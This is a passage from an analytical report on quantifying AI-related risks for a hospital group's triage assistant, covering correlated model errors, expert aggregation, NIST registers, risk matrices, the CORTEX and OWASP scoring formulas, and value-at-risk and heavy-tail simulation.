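Each Fᵢ describes one quantity by itself, such as the hours of delay at one site, and converts a delay into a rank, such as "longer than in 99% of months". The copula C gives the probability that particular ranks occur together. An analyst can therefore fit each site's distribution to its own records and separately choose how the sites depend on each other.

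That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose one site is having a month among its worst 1%. If the sites are independent, the chance that a second site is also having a month among its worst 1% is 1%. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 13%. A t-copula makes joint extremes more common, and its degrees of freedom control how common they are. With four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance is about 29%. The group would need records of many months in which several sites did very badly to tell which copula is right, and it is unlikely to have them. It might also need 45 correlations, one for each pair of sites.

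Perrier deals with the shortage of AI failure data by starting with a "lookalike" distribution, borrowed from a similar process, and revising it as real data arrives. This seems more reliable for estimating risk at individual sites than for estimating the dependence between them. Records of human triage might suggest how long delays usually last, but not how likely a shared AI system is to fail at ten hospitals at once, because nurses at different hospitals don't all start making the same mistake at the same time.

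Failures can also spread from one part of a system to another. If one emergency department fails and sends its patients to a second, the second may become overloaded. Perrier suggests modelling such sequences with Markov chains, in which a system has a set probability of moving from one state to another, with states such as normal operation, partial failure and major failure. Introducing AI might make partial failures rarer but direct jumps to major failure more likely.

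Murray and colleagues mention copulas but leave them out of their cyber models for simplicity. They also don't model a link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they accept that better odds would probably attract more attackers. Omitting that link probably makes their totals too low, since large numbers of attackers would tend to coincide with high success rates.

### Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

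Hospitals that buy models from different vendors may still be exposed to some of the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

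Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A hospital that wants two independent systems should therefore ask each vendor what its product is built on.

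Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the result, because accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

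These results come from tests and a simulation, so they don't show how often deployed systems fail together. They are also more relevant to some of the hospital group's risks than to others. Two vendors are unlikely to release a faulty update on the same day, so using both would protect well against that risk. Using both might protect much less against missed emergencies. If each model missed 1% of urgent cases independently, both would miss one urgent case in 10,000. If the second model missed half of the cases that the first missed, both would miss one in 200.

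### Combining experts who disagree

The group also has to combine its experts' estimates. Suppose one expert thinks a faulty update would harm about 10 patients, and another thinks about 190. Averaging the two gives 100, which neither expert believes. If the group can cope with up to 150 harmed patients, it could conclude from the average that it is safe, even though one expert expects more harm than it can cope with.

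SaferAI avoids this by using a single expert's answers, picked at random, for each draw of its simulation. In the example, about half the draws would be near 10 and half near 190. Their mean would still be 100, so the expected loss would not change, but the group could see that it had about a 50% chance of exceeding its limit.

Taking every input from the same expert also prevents the error of averaging each factor separately across experts. Suppose two experts assess a clinic's website. One expects 100 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success. The other expects two attacks, each with a 50% chance, so both expect one successful attack a year. If an analyst averages their estimates for each factor, the result is 51 attacks with a 25.5% chance of success, or about 13 successful attacks a year. Sampling one expert at a time gives the correct average of one.

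With a panel of only nine experts, each supplies about 11% of the draws, so one expert with extreme views can determine the entire top 5% of the results. Readers should be able to see each expert's results separately, to tell whether a high upper limit reflects general concern or one person's opinion.

SaferAI's simulated experts are five versions of the same language model, and it takes a simple average of their estimates, which hides any disagreement between them. Asking models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the typical error by only about 8% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with about 32%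 when it is 0.2.

The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from earlier research. Surprising events also make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation between their errors even if they reasoned independently. Still, agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

### Money, lives and rights

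SaferAI measures the harm from cyberattacks in dollars, while the surveys of biological risk in the previous section counted deaths. The hospital group faces both kinds of harm, as well as violations of patients' rights, such as worse triage for people who speak little English. It can't add these together without deciding how much of one harm is equivalent to a given amount of another.

The best reason to make that decision openly is that the group will make it anyway. Suppose that extra nurses to recheck the assistant's decisions would cost $2 million a year and prevent one death every five years, or $10 million per death prevented. If the group rejects the proposal and spends the money on protecting records, it has in effect decided that the better protection is worth more than preventing those deaths. A stated exchange rate would let outsiders challenge that decision and would stop one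 department from spending $30 million to prevent a death while another refuses to spend $1 million.

But a single total can hide who gains and who loses. If the assistant saves the group $5 million a year and causes $4 million worth of harm to patients, the total looks good, although the patients get none of the savings. Many people would also reject the idea that enough savings can justify discrimination. Losses of equal dollar value may also need different responses. NIST's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023) points out that an organisation can transfer some financial losses to an insurer but often can't transfer other losses, such as the loss of customers' trust.

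A reasonable compromise is to add up each kind of harm separately, set a limit for each, and calculate the exchange rate between harms at which a decision would change. The group's board would then only need to decide whether preventing a death is worth more or less than $10 million, rather than put an exact value on a life. Rights violations may still need a fixed limit that applies regardless of any savings.

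### NIST's enterprise-wide register

The draft guide on enterprise-wide risk that NIST opened for comment in October 2026, SP 800-221r1, revises a 2023 edition. In that edition, NIST has staff record technology risks in risk registers, which are lists of risks and what is known about them. Managers then combine the registers at each level of the organisation:

1. They normalise the entries by making definitions and values consistent and removing duplicates.
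2. They aggregate similar risks into a shorter list, which feeds into a register for the whole enterprise.
3. Senior leaders prioritise the enterprise register to produce a risk profile, which they use to allocate money and responsibility.

The new draft of *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), open for comment until 7 December, still uses risk registers as input to the enterprise risk profile. According to NIST, the revision also recognises multiple ways to quantify risk, within each technology discipline and across all of them.

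The 2023 edition noted that AI was increasingly a factor in enterprise risk and quoted the AI framework's advice to treat AI risks alongside others, such as cybersecurity and privacy. In its summary of the new draft, NIST refers to AI as "super intelligence". This follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A November draft on attacks against machine learning, which NIST (2026) calls an "SI Report", also uses the new term.

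The word "superintelligence" could mislead readers of these drafts. It typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Here it replaces "AI", so it would include the hospital group's triage assistant.

Suppose each of the group's ten sites records a 1% chance that the update will fail there. Because all ten failures would happen together, the group's combined register needs one entry, with a 1% probability and the harm from losing triage at ten sites. If a manager treats the ten entries as duplicates and deletes nine, the probability will still be right, but the register will include the harm at only one site. Adding the entries gives the right expected number of failures, 0.1, but the manager may not notice that the failures would coincide.

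The risk might not reach the group's managers. NIST lets staff leave a risk off a register if its exposure is low enough. Each site might reasonably decide that a 1% chance of a local failure is too small to record, especially if it assumes other hospitals could take its patients. Somebody at group level therefore has to look for shared causes directly, starting with a list of the sites that use each vendor's model.

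Risk capacity, NIST's term for the maximum amount of risk an organisation can endure, applies to the combined risk. For the hospital group, it might be the number of sites that can lose triage on the same day before emergency patients have nowhere else to go. If that number is four, the group can survive a failure at any one site, but not a faulty update that reaches all ten.

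## Ranking risks with matrices and composite scores

Once the hospital group has a list of risks, it has to decide which to deal with first. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by a likelihood band and a severity band. In one common method, which *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* describes, the designer numbers the bands on each axis from 1 to 5, multiplies the two numbers to fill each cell, and sorts the cells into groups with similar products. The group's matrix might look like this, with illustrative bands:

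| Likelihood per year | 1: below $10,000 | 2: $10,000 to $100,000 | 3: $100,000 to $1 million | 4: $1 million to $10 million | 5: above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5:** above 70% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **4:** 30 to 70% | 4 | 8 | 12 (claim) | 16 | 20 |
| **3:** 10 to 30% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| **2:** 2 to 10% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **1:** below 2% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (leak) |

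Suppose the managers colour scores of 1 to 4 green, 5 to 9 yellow and 10 or more red. In workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green usually means a risk is tolerable and red means it is not. Yellow means staff should reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable before deciding whether to tolerate it. The preferred practice is to treat the colours as aids to decisions, not as rules.

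### A reversed ranking

The group has a 50% chance each year of a malpractice claim that would cost $300,000. This puts the claim in likelihood band 4 and severity band 3, so it scores 12 and is red. The leak of patient records has a 1% chance each year and would cost $50 million. This puts it in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5, so it scores 5 and is yellow. But the claim's expected loss is $150,000 a year and the leak's is $500,000, so managers who followed the matrix would deal with the smaller risk first.

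The labels cause the error because they shrink the difference in severity more than the difference in likelihood. The leak would cost 167 times as much as the claim, but their severity labels are 5 and 3. The claim is 50 times as likely as the leak, but their likelihood labels are 4 and 1.

The group could reduce this problem by making each band ten times the previous one on both axes and adding the labels instead of multiplying them. The labels would then work like logarithms, so adding them would correspond to multiplying probability by loss. A likelihood of 10% or more would be band 5 and a likelihood of 1 to 10% would be band 4, so the claim would score 5 + 3 = 8 and the leak 4 + 5 = 9. If every band had a floor and a ceiling, two risks could still be in the wrong order only if their totals differed by one.

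Bands also distort the size of improvements. If better security cut the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.01%, the expected loss would fall from $500,000 to $5,000, but the leak would still score 5 in the original matrix. If the chance of a claim fell from 31% to 29%, the expected loss would fall by only $6,000, but the claim's score would drop from 12 to 9 and its color would change from red to yellow.

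### When matrices are worse than guessing

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

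Suppose, for example, that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A two-by-two matrix splits both axes at 0.5. Hazards that are low on both axes get a low rating, and hazards that are high on one get a medium rating.

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
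| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

Every hazard rated medium is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. A manager who used the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low hazard was the larger risk would always be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin and being right half the time.

Among real hazards, frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, though not perfectly. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that organisations have worked to make the most serious hazards rare. They tested the problem on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data and severity criteria from the UK's National Health Service. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the worst case of −1.

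The matrix did better than the theory might suggest. Every infection rated medium was a larger risk than every infection rated low, although the low-rated risks differed by a factor of about 1,000. No infection was rated high or very high, so the researchers generated four more data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated medium despite being smaller risks than a real virus rated low. The error can therefore occur with realistic figures, although it did not occur among the actual infections. The comparison also depends on the researchers' own severity scores, which make HIV 10,000 times as severe as the mildest viruses.

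Some errors come from careless design. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix can agree with the underlying quantitative ranking only if its designer follows certain rules, which many designers don't follow. A review of oil industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The hospital group's matrix has the same fault, because its red cell for the claim includes expected losses as low as $30,000 a year, while its yellow cell for the leak has no upper limit.

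### How people read them

Even a well-designed matrix is useful only if people understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The researchers showed participants imaginary flood risks, on scales where each band was five times the one before, and asked 18 questions that required comparing risks.

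In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix answered 7.6 questions correctly on average, compared with 7.2 for people who read the same information in a short paragraph. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the second, the researchers changed the labels for half the participants from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Participants with the new labels averaged 10.4 correct answers, compared with 7.6 for the others, although the researchers had told both groups that each band was five times the previous one. The new labels still helped when the researchers left out the questions that participants could answer by reading the labels directly.

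The hospital group could similarly relabel its severity bands 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The claim would then score 4 × 100 = 400 and the leak 1 × 10,000 = 10,000. This ranks them correctly, but the leak's score is 25 times the claim's when its expected loss is only about three times as large. The likelihood labels also need to be rescaled.

Colours can distort decisions too. A leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, where the same research team worked, reports that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference. The hospital's managers might spend money moving the claim from red to yellow when the same money could reduce the expected loss from the leak by far more without changing the leak's colour. The Winton Centre recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform people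 rather than persuade them.

Participants in these two experiments looked at one or two risks at a time, and most were not risk managers. The results therefore show that labels matter to newcomers, but they are weaker evidence of how an experienced team would use a register of fifty risks.

### Why organisations still use them

A team can fill in a matrix in a single meeting. An international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths, but warns that ratings vary a good deal between people. That variation can reveal useful disagreements. If an engineer puts the leak in likelihood band 1 and a doctor puts it in band 4, the group needs to discuss why, whatever the final score. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

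Cox also said that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence are positively correlated, according to Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software. In that case, the likeliest hazards tend to be the worst, so even a crude method will usually rank them first. But Wolters Kluwer argues that people should spend less time debating whether a likelihood is 3 or 4 and more time working out how accidents could happen and whether the safeguards are reliable.

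Speed is a weaker reason to use matrices than it seems. A panel like SaferAI's takes weeks, but writing "about 1%, about $50 million" takes hardly longer than writing "1, 5", and people can have the same discussion about the numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with value ranges and probability distributions. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but bases its warnings on probabilistic forecasts, so that people can check the warnings against what happens.

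A sensible compromise for the hospital group would be to use the matrix to set aside clearly small risks and estimate the rest numerically. It should also estimate every risk in the top severity band, however unlikely, because that band has no upper limit.

### Taking the CORTEX score apart

A composite score is a single number made by weighting and adding several ratings. *CORTEX* proposes probably the fullest one for AI. Its researchers sorted failures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 reports, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. They rated each group's likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 0 to 5 and combined the two ratings with a curve:

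U = 1 − exp(−k·L·I)

In the published results, k is 3 and the researchers divide L·I by 25, its maximum, so that it runs from 0 to 1. They then add five modifiers, each also between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the setting, G the level of governance, T the technical exposure, E the exposure to the public and R the residual risk. A score of 0.85 or more is critical, 0.70 or more is high, 0.50 or more is moderate, 0.30 or more is low, and anything below that is minimal. The next section covers the framework's simulation layer.

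The researchers published their weights and inputs, so anyone can check the results. Their main table covers a general-purpose chatbot, and these are five of its 29 rows:

| Vulnerability group | L × I | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 25 | 0.950 | 0.770 |
| Leaks of personal data | 20 | 0.909 | 0.756 |
| False outputs | 12 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Goals that training has distorted | 5 | 0.451 | 0.595 |
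| Abuse of feedback loops | 0 | 0.000 | 0.438 |

The five modifiers have the same values in every row, so they add 0.4375 to every score. A group with zero likelihood therefore scores 0.438, more than half as much as the worst group. Constant modifiers also cannot affect the order, so the 29 groups are ranked as they would be in an ordinary risk matrix that multiplies L by I. The method lets an analyst give different groups different modifiers, but the table doesn't do this.

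The constant also limits every risk in this chatbot to a score between 0.4375 and 0.7875, so no risk can fall in two of the five tiers, minimal and critical.

The curve flattens towards the top, although the researchers say it makes severe combinations "escalate disproportionately". Raising L × I from 5 to 10 increases U by 0.248, while raising it from 20 to 25 increases U by only 0.041. The researchers suggest a steeper curve for cautious fields such as healthcare. With k at 5, raising L × I from 20 to 25 would increase U by only 0.012, so a hospital would find it even harder to tell its worst risks apart.

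The mistake probably comes from economics, where the curve measures how good an outcome is and a flattening curve represents caution. If each extra dollar of wealth is worth less than the one before, each extra dollar of loss matters more. But when a higher number means a worse outcome, a cautious curve should get steeper.

### Counts of incidents are not likelihoods

*CORTEX* bases each group's likelihood on how many incidents it has in the database relative to other groups. Like other incident data, these counts leave out unreported failures and uses that caused no harm. A biased hiring tool may attract more attention than a triage error in a busy hospital, and the paper describes healthcare, education and biometrics as underreported. A rare failure in a product with a billion users can also look more likely than a common failure in a product with a thousand. Because the ratings are relative,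 they would stay the same if every kind of incident became ten times as common.

The table gives abuse of feedback loops a likelihood of zero, although the researchers counted three incidents of it. They say they assigned all of the 1,200 or more incidents to groups, but the group totals add up to 624. Under their stated rule, the most frequent quarter of groups, or about seven, should get a likelihood of 5, but only three do. If the rule were applied, leaks of personal data would tie with discriminatory outcomes for first place.

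Better governance can even raise the risk score. The researchers give higher values of G to systems under stricter regulation, which is reasonable if regulation is a sign of danger, but also to organisations with documented and audited procedures. A company that improved its procedures enough to raise G from 0.75 to 0.95 would add 0.03 to its score, about twice the effect of an increase in L × I from 20 to 25.

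The hospital group could score its own risks with the default modifiers for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, which add 0.5625. With the matrix ratings above, the claim would score 0.83 and the leak 0.72. The order would still be reversed, and both risks would now be "high". The modifiers alone would make a risk that could never happen "moderate".

The list of 29 groups is more useful than the score. The hospital's managers could check it for failures they had forgotten, then estimate the probability and cost of each one themselves.

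### OWASP's score for AI agents

Security teams already use composite scores to decide which software flaws to fix first. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted it for AI agents, which can pursue goals and use other software with little supervision. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. The score is:

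score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the flaw's CVSS score. F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features that could make the flaw more dangerous, such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. M is 1 without effective safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

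Suppose the triage assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6, T is 0.97 and there are no safeguards. If the assistant only sorts patients and F is 2, the score is 6.8, which is medium. If the vendor lets the assistant remember patients and dispatch ambulances without approval, an attacker could do more with the same flaw, so F might rise to 7 and the score to 8.7, which is high.

This formula is better than the one in *CORTEX* in one respect, because the system's features increase the severity of a particular flaw instead of adding the same amount to everything. When the features contribute more to the score than the flaw does, OWASP advises limiting what the agent can do instead of concentrating on fixing the flaw.

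As a ranking, it has some of the same problems. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, while the new scores run from 7.1 to 10.0:

| Severity | By CVSS | By OWASP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

Only one pair of flaws swaps places in these examples, although OWASP says the method can greatly change the order. OWASP also tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so a team that could fix only two of the seven critical flaws would need another way to choose which two.

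OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, that nobody should average them, and that the decimals do not show a real difference in risk. It also calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards provisional. With that multiplier, no safeguard can lower the score by more than a third, yet safeguards that cut the chance of the hospital's leak from 1% to 0.01% would remove 99% of the expected loss.

The score also leaves out how often attackers will target a particular organisation and how much a successful attack would cost it. Two hospitals with the same flaw would get the same score even if one held ten times as many patient records.

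### Ranking by loss, by the tail and by cost

The hospital group has already estimated probabilities and losses for several risks, so it can rank them without scores. A third risk to compare is break-ins, which happen about twice a year and cost $50,000 each.

| Risk | Matrix score | Expected loss per year | Can it cost more than $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 12 | $150,000 | No |
| Break-ins | 10 | $100,000 | Almost never |
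| Leak | 5 | $500,000 | Yes |

The leak ranks first by expected loss but last in the matrix. The group can also rank risks by how much each contributes to the tail. On these figures, the leak accounts for nearly all the years in which the group would lose more than $10 million. This ranking is most useful when expected losses are similar but one risk could ruin the organisation, as with the two software faults in the first section.

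The group can't decide where to spend its money from either ranking alone, because the largest risk may be expensive to reduce. Cox likewise argues that organisations can't allocate resources effectively using only the risk categories in a matrix. The group also needs to know what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. Dividing the risk removed by the cost comes closest to what NIST asks for in Manage 1.2, because it accounts for likelihood, impact and resources together.

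Suppose the group is considering three safeguards. Better medical records would cut the chance of a claim from 50% to 30%. Physical security keys would stop attackers from logging in with stolen passwords, reducing their success rate at that step from 20% to 6%. Patching the software would reduce the same rate to 15%. Security keys and patching would each make both leaks and break-ins less common. The costs and the effect of better records are illustrative.

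| Safeguard | Cost per year | Expected loss removed per year | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better medical records | $20,000 | $60,000 | $3.00 |
| Security keys | $200,000 | $420,000 | $2.10 |
| Patching | $100,000 | $150,000 | $1.50 |

Better records are the best value, although they address a much smaller risk than the leak. But the group shouldn't just work down the list until the money runs out. With a budget of $200,000, it would buy better records, be unable to afford the keys, and buy patching instead. Together, these would remove $210,000 of expected loss, half as much as spending the whole budget on keys.

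A safeguard's value can also depend on what the group has already bought. Once the keys close the password route, patching closes the only remaining route. It then removes $180,000 a year instead of $150,000, so the group should recalculate the table after each purchase.

If the group is mainly worried about ruin, it can instead divide each safeguard's reduction in the chance of an extreme loss by its cost. The keys would cut the annual chance of a $50 million loss from 1% to 0.3%, while better records would not change it. For harms to patients, the group can compare safeguards by the cost of each death prevented, as it did for the rechecking nurses.

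These ratios are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. In 11 of the 16 combinations of inputs that the group considered earlier, the leak's expected loss was $281,000 a year or less. If the keys removed 70% of that, they would save less than $200,000 a year from leaks, so without the savings on break-ins they would cost more than they saved. Before buying them, the group might spend a little money to find out how often attackers try to get in.

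## Simulating rare and extreme losses

An expected loss tells the hospital group roughly what to budget for each year, but not how much money it would need to survive an unusually bad one. To estimate that, the group can simulate many possible years and look at the worst of them. Insurers and banks have long used this method, which has five steps:

1. Draw the number of events in one year, such as three break-ins, one malpractice claim and no leak.
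2. Draw a size for each event.
3. Add up the sizes to get the year's total loss.
4. Repeat these steps many times, perhaps for 100,000 simulated years.
5. Sort the totals and see how bad the worst years are.

Analysts often model the number of events with a Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With an average of two break-ins a year, about 14% of simulated years would have none and about 5% would have five or more.

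Analysts usually summarise the worst years with two numbers. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a year will exceed only with a chosen small probability. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the cases that are worse than the value at risk. If L is the annual loss and α is the chosen level, such as 95%, the formal definitions are:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

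In 100,000 simulated years, the 95% value at risk is the loss that separates the worst 5,000 years from the rest, and the expected shortfall is the average loss in those 5,000 years.

As Perrier notes, critics object that value at risk ignores how bad the losses beyond it are. For example, the leak of patient records has a 1% chance of happening each year, so 99% of years have no leak, and both the 95% and the 99% value at risk are zero. The group could truthfully report a value at risk of zero for its largest risk, even though the 99% expected shortfall is $50 million.

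Value at risk can also jump. In 11 of the 16 combinations of inputs the group considered earlier, the leak's 99% value at risk is zero, and in the other five it is $50 million. The expected shortfall changes more gradually, from about $3 million to $50 million.

The group can include this uncertainty by drawing one of the 16 combinations before simulating each batch of years. Murray and colleagues left this kind of two-level simulation out of their method for simplicity, but they list it as a possible extension.

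### Why values at risk don't add up

Suppose two of the group's departments each have an independent 4% chance per year of losing $10 million. These figures are illustrative.

| | One department | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no loss | 96% | 92.16% |
| Chance of losing $10 million | 4% | 7.68% |
| Chance of losing $20 million | 0 | 0.16% |
| 95% value at risk | 0 | $10 million |
| 95% expected shortfall | $8 million | $10.3 million |

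Each department correctly reports a 95% value at risk of zero. A manager who added the two figures would get zero, but the group's 95% value at risk is $10 million. The departments would still report zero if each possible loss were $10 billion.

A manager could exploit this by splitting a risk between departments. A 6% chance of losing $10 million has a 95% value at risk of $10 million, but if two departments each took on a 3% chance of that loss, both would report a value at risk of zero.

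Adding expected shortfalls is safer because the sum may be too high, as it is here at $16 million, but is never too low. However, analysts have to estimate the size of the very worst losses, which they usually have the least data about.

### The shape of the losses

Until now, every malpractice claim against the hospital group has cost $300,000. Real claims vary, so suppose instead that $300,000 is the average. The group might choose either of two common distributions for the size of a claim. Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the claims follow a bell curve. Under a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100,000 and an exponent of 1.5, the chance that a claim exceeds x dollars is:

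P(claim > x) = (100,000/x)^1.5

An analyst can choose the lognormal's parameters so that the two distributions have the same mean and the same median.

| Size of a claim | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $159,000 | $159,000 |
| Mean | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| One claim in 100 exceeds | $2.15 million | $2.19 million |
| Average of those claims | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |
| One claim in 1,000 exceeds | $10 million | $5.2 million |
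| Average of those claims | $30 million | $7.5 million |

Both distributions have heavy tails, so very large claims are far more common than under a bell curve, but the Pareto's tail is much heavier. For a single claim, the 99% value at risk is almost the same under both, but the 99% expected shortfall is nearly twice as large under the Pareto.

The group probably can't tell from its records which tail is right. It could tell which distribution fits the small claims, because about a third of lognormal claims would be below $100,000 and no Pareto claims would be. But claims could follow a lognormal distribution up to $2 million and a Pareto beyond that, and only very large claims would reveal this. The group has about one claim of any size every two years, so it would need about 200 years to collect 100 claims. Even then, the chance that at least one had exceeded $10 million would be only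 10% if the Pareto were correct and about 1% if the lognormal were.

A heavy tail can make even the average hard to estimate. Under the Pareto, the largest 0.1% of claims account for a tenth of the total cost, so an organisation that has never had such a claim will tend to underestimate its expected loss. Running more simulated years doesn't help, because the computer can only draw from the distribution the analyst chose.

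### Simulations with no room for disaster

*CORTEX* includes a simulation layer that its researchers say can model "long-tail risks". For each group of vulnerabilities, the simulation varies the likelihood and impact ratings by up to 10% in either direction, makes small random changes to the five modifiers, and recalculates the composite score. The default is 10,000 runs, but the researchers used 1,000 in their demonstration.

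In the ten simulated vulnerability groups, the 90th percentile of the score is only 0.012 to 0.016 above the median, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method could hardly have produced a much wider spread, since small changes in the ratings barely move the score. Raising the likelihood of a personal data leak by 10%, for example, adds less than 0.01 to its score. The simulation draws slightly different ratings instead of events, so none of the runs contains a leak. It measures how sensitive the score is to small disagreements about the ratings, which is useful but has little to do with tail risk.

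The published results also don't match the method. Two of the vulnerability groups have a likelihood of zero, and varying zero by 10% leaves it at zero. Each group's median score should therefore be about 0.4375, but the researchers report 0.4413 and 0.4417. These differences are small, but about ten times the typical sampling error for 1,000 runs. The researchers also say that lowering the residual risk rating from 0.60 to 0.55 often raised one group's score by 0.02 to 0.03, but their formula gives a decrease of 0.0075.

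*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) simulates losses in dollars. In one example, criminals tamper with an AI system's data so that the system favours men over women in a selection process. Over 1,000 simulated years, the mean annual loss is $55,884 and the 90th percentile is $87,879.

But every input has a fixed maximum. The simulation allows at most ten attacks a year, each costing at most $8,000 in lost productivity and $14,000 in fines and judgments, so no simulated year can cost more than $220,000. The legal limits on fines are far higher. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, notes that the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for violations involving high-risk systems, which include systems for selecting job applicants.

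Enríquez then removes the highest and lowest tenths of the simulated years, because the distribution is "unstable" at its ends, and reports the 95th percentile of the rest, $81,589, as the value at risk. This is about the 86th percentile of the full distribution (10% + 0.95 × 80%), so losses exceed it in about 14% of simulated years instead of 5%. Removing the worst tenth discards the losses that a tail measure should describe. The instability was a reason to run more simulations, since 1,000 runs leave only 50 years in the worst 5%.

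SaferAI's simulations have a related limitation, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average loss, not the variation among individual losses. An expert might say that the average malpractice claim costs between $200,000 and $500,000. A simulation based on that range would never include a $10 million claim, even if the expert knew that such claims occur. The distributions that SaferAI fits to the experts' answers also have upper limits. The researchers conclude that their method probably underestimates the total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

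### Extending or borrowing a record

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that can estimate the probability of losses larger than any in the data. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its most useful result here is that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

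P(loss > u + y, given that loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold, y is the excess over it, β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and if ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite. The earlier Pareto distribution of claims has a ξ of 2/3.

This lets an analyst fit the largest losses without assuming that they follow the same pattern as small ones. But doing this well takes many large losses. Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 claims from many hospitals, and the claims follow the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5. An analyst who used the largest 50 would typically estimate an exponent between 1.1 and 1.9. With an exponent of 1.1, one claim in 1,000 would exceed about $26 million, and the claims above that amount would average about $280 million. With an exponent of 1.9, one in 1,000 would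 exceed about $6 million, and the claims above that amount would average about $12 million.

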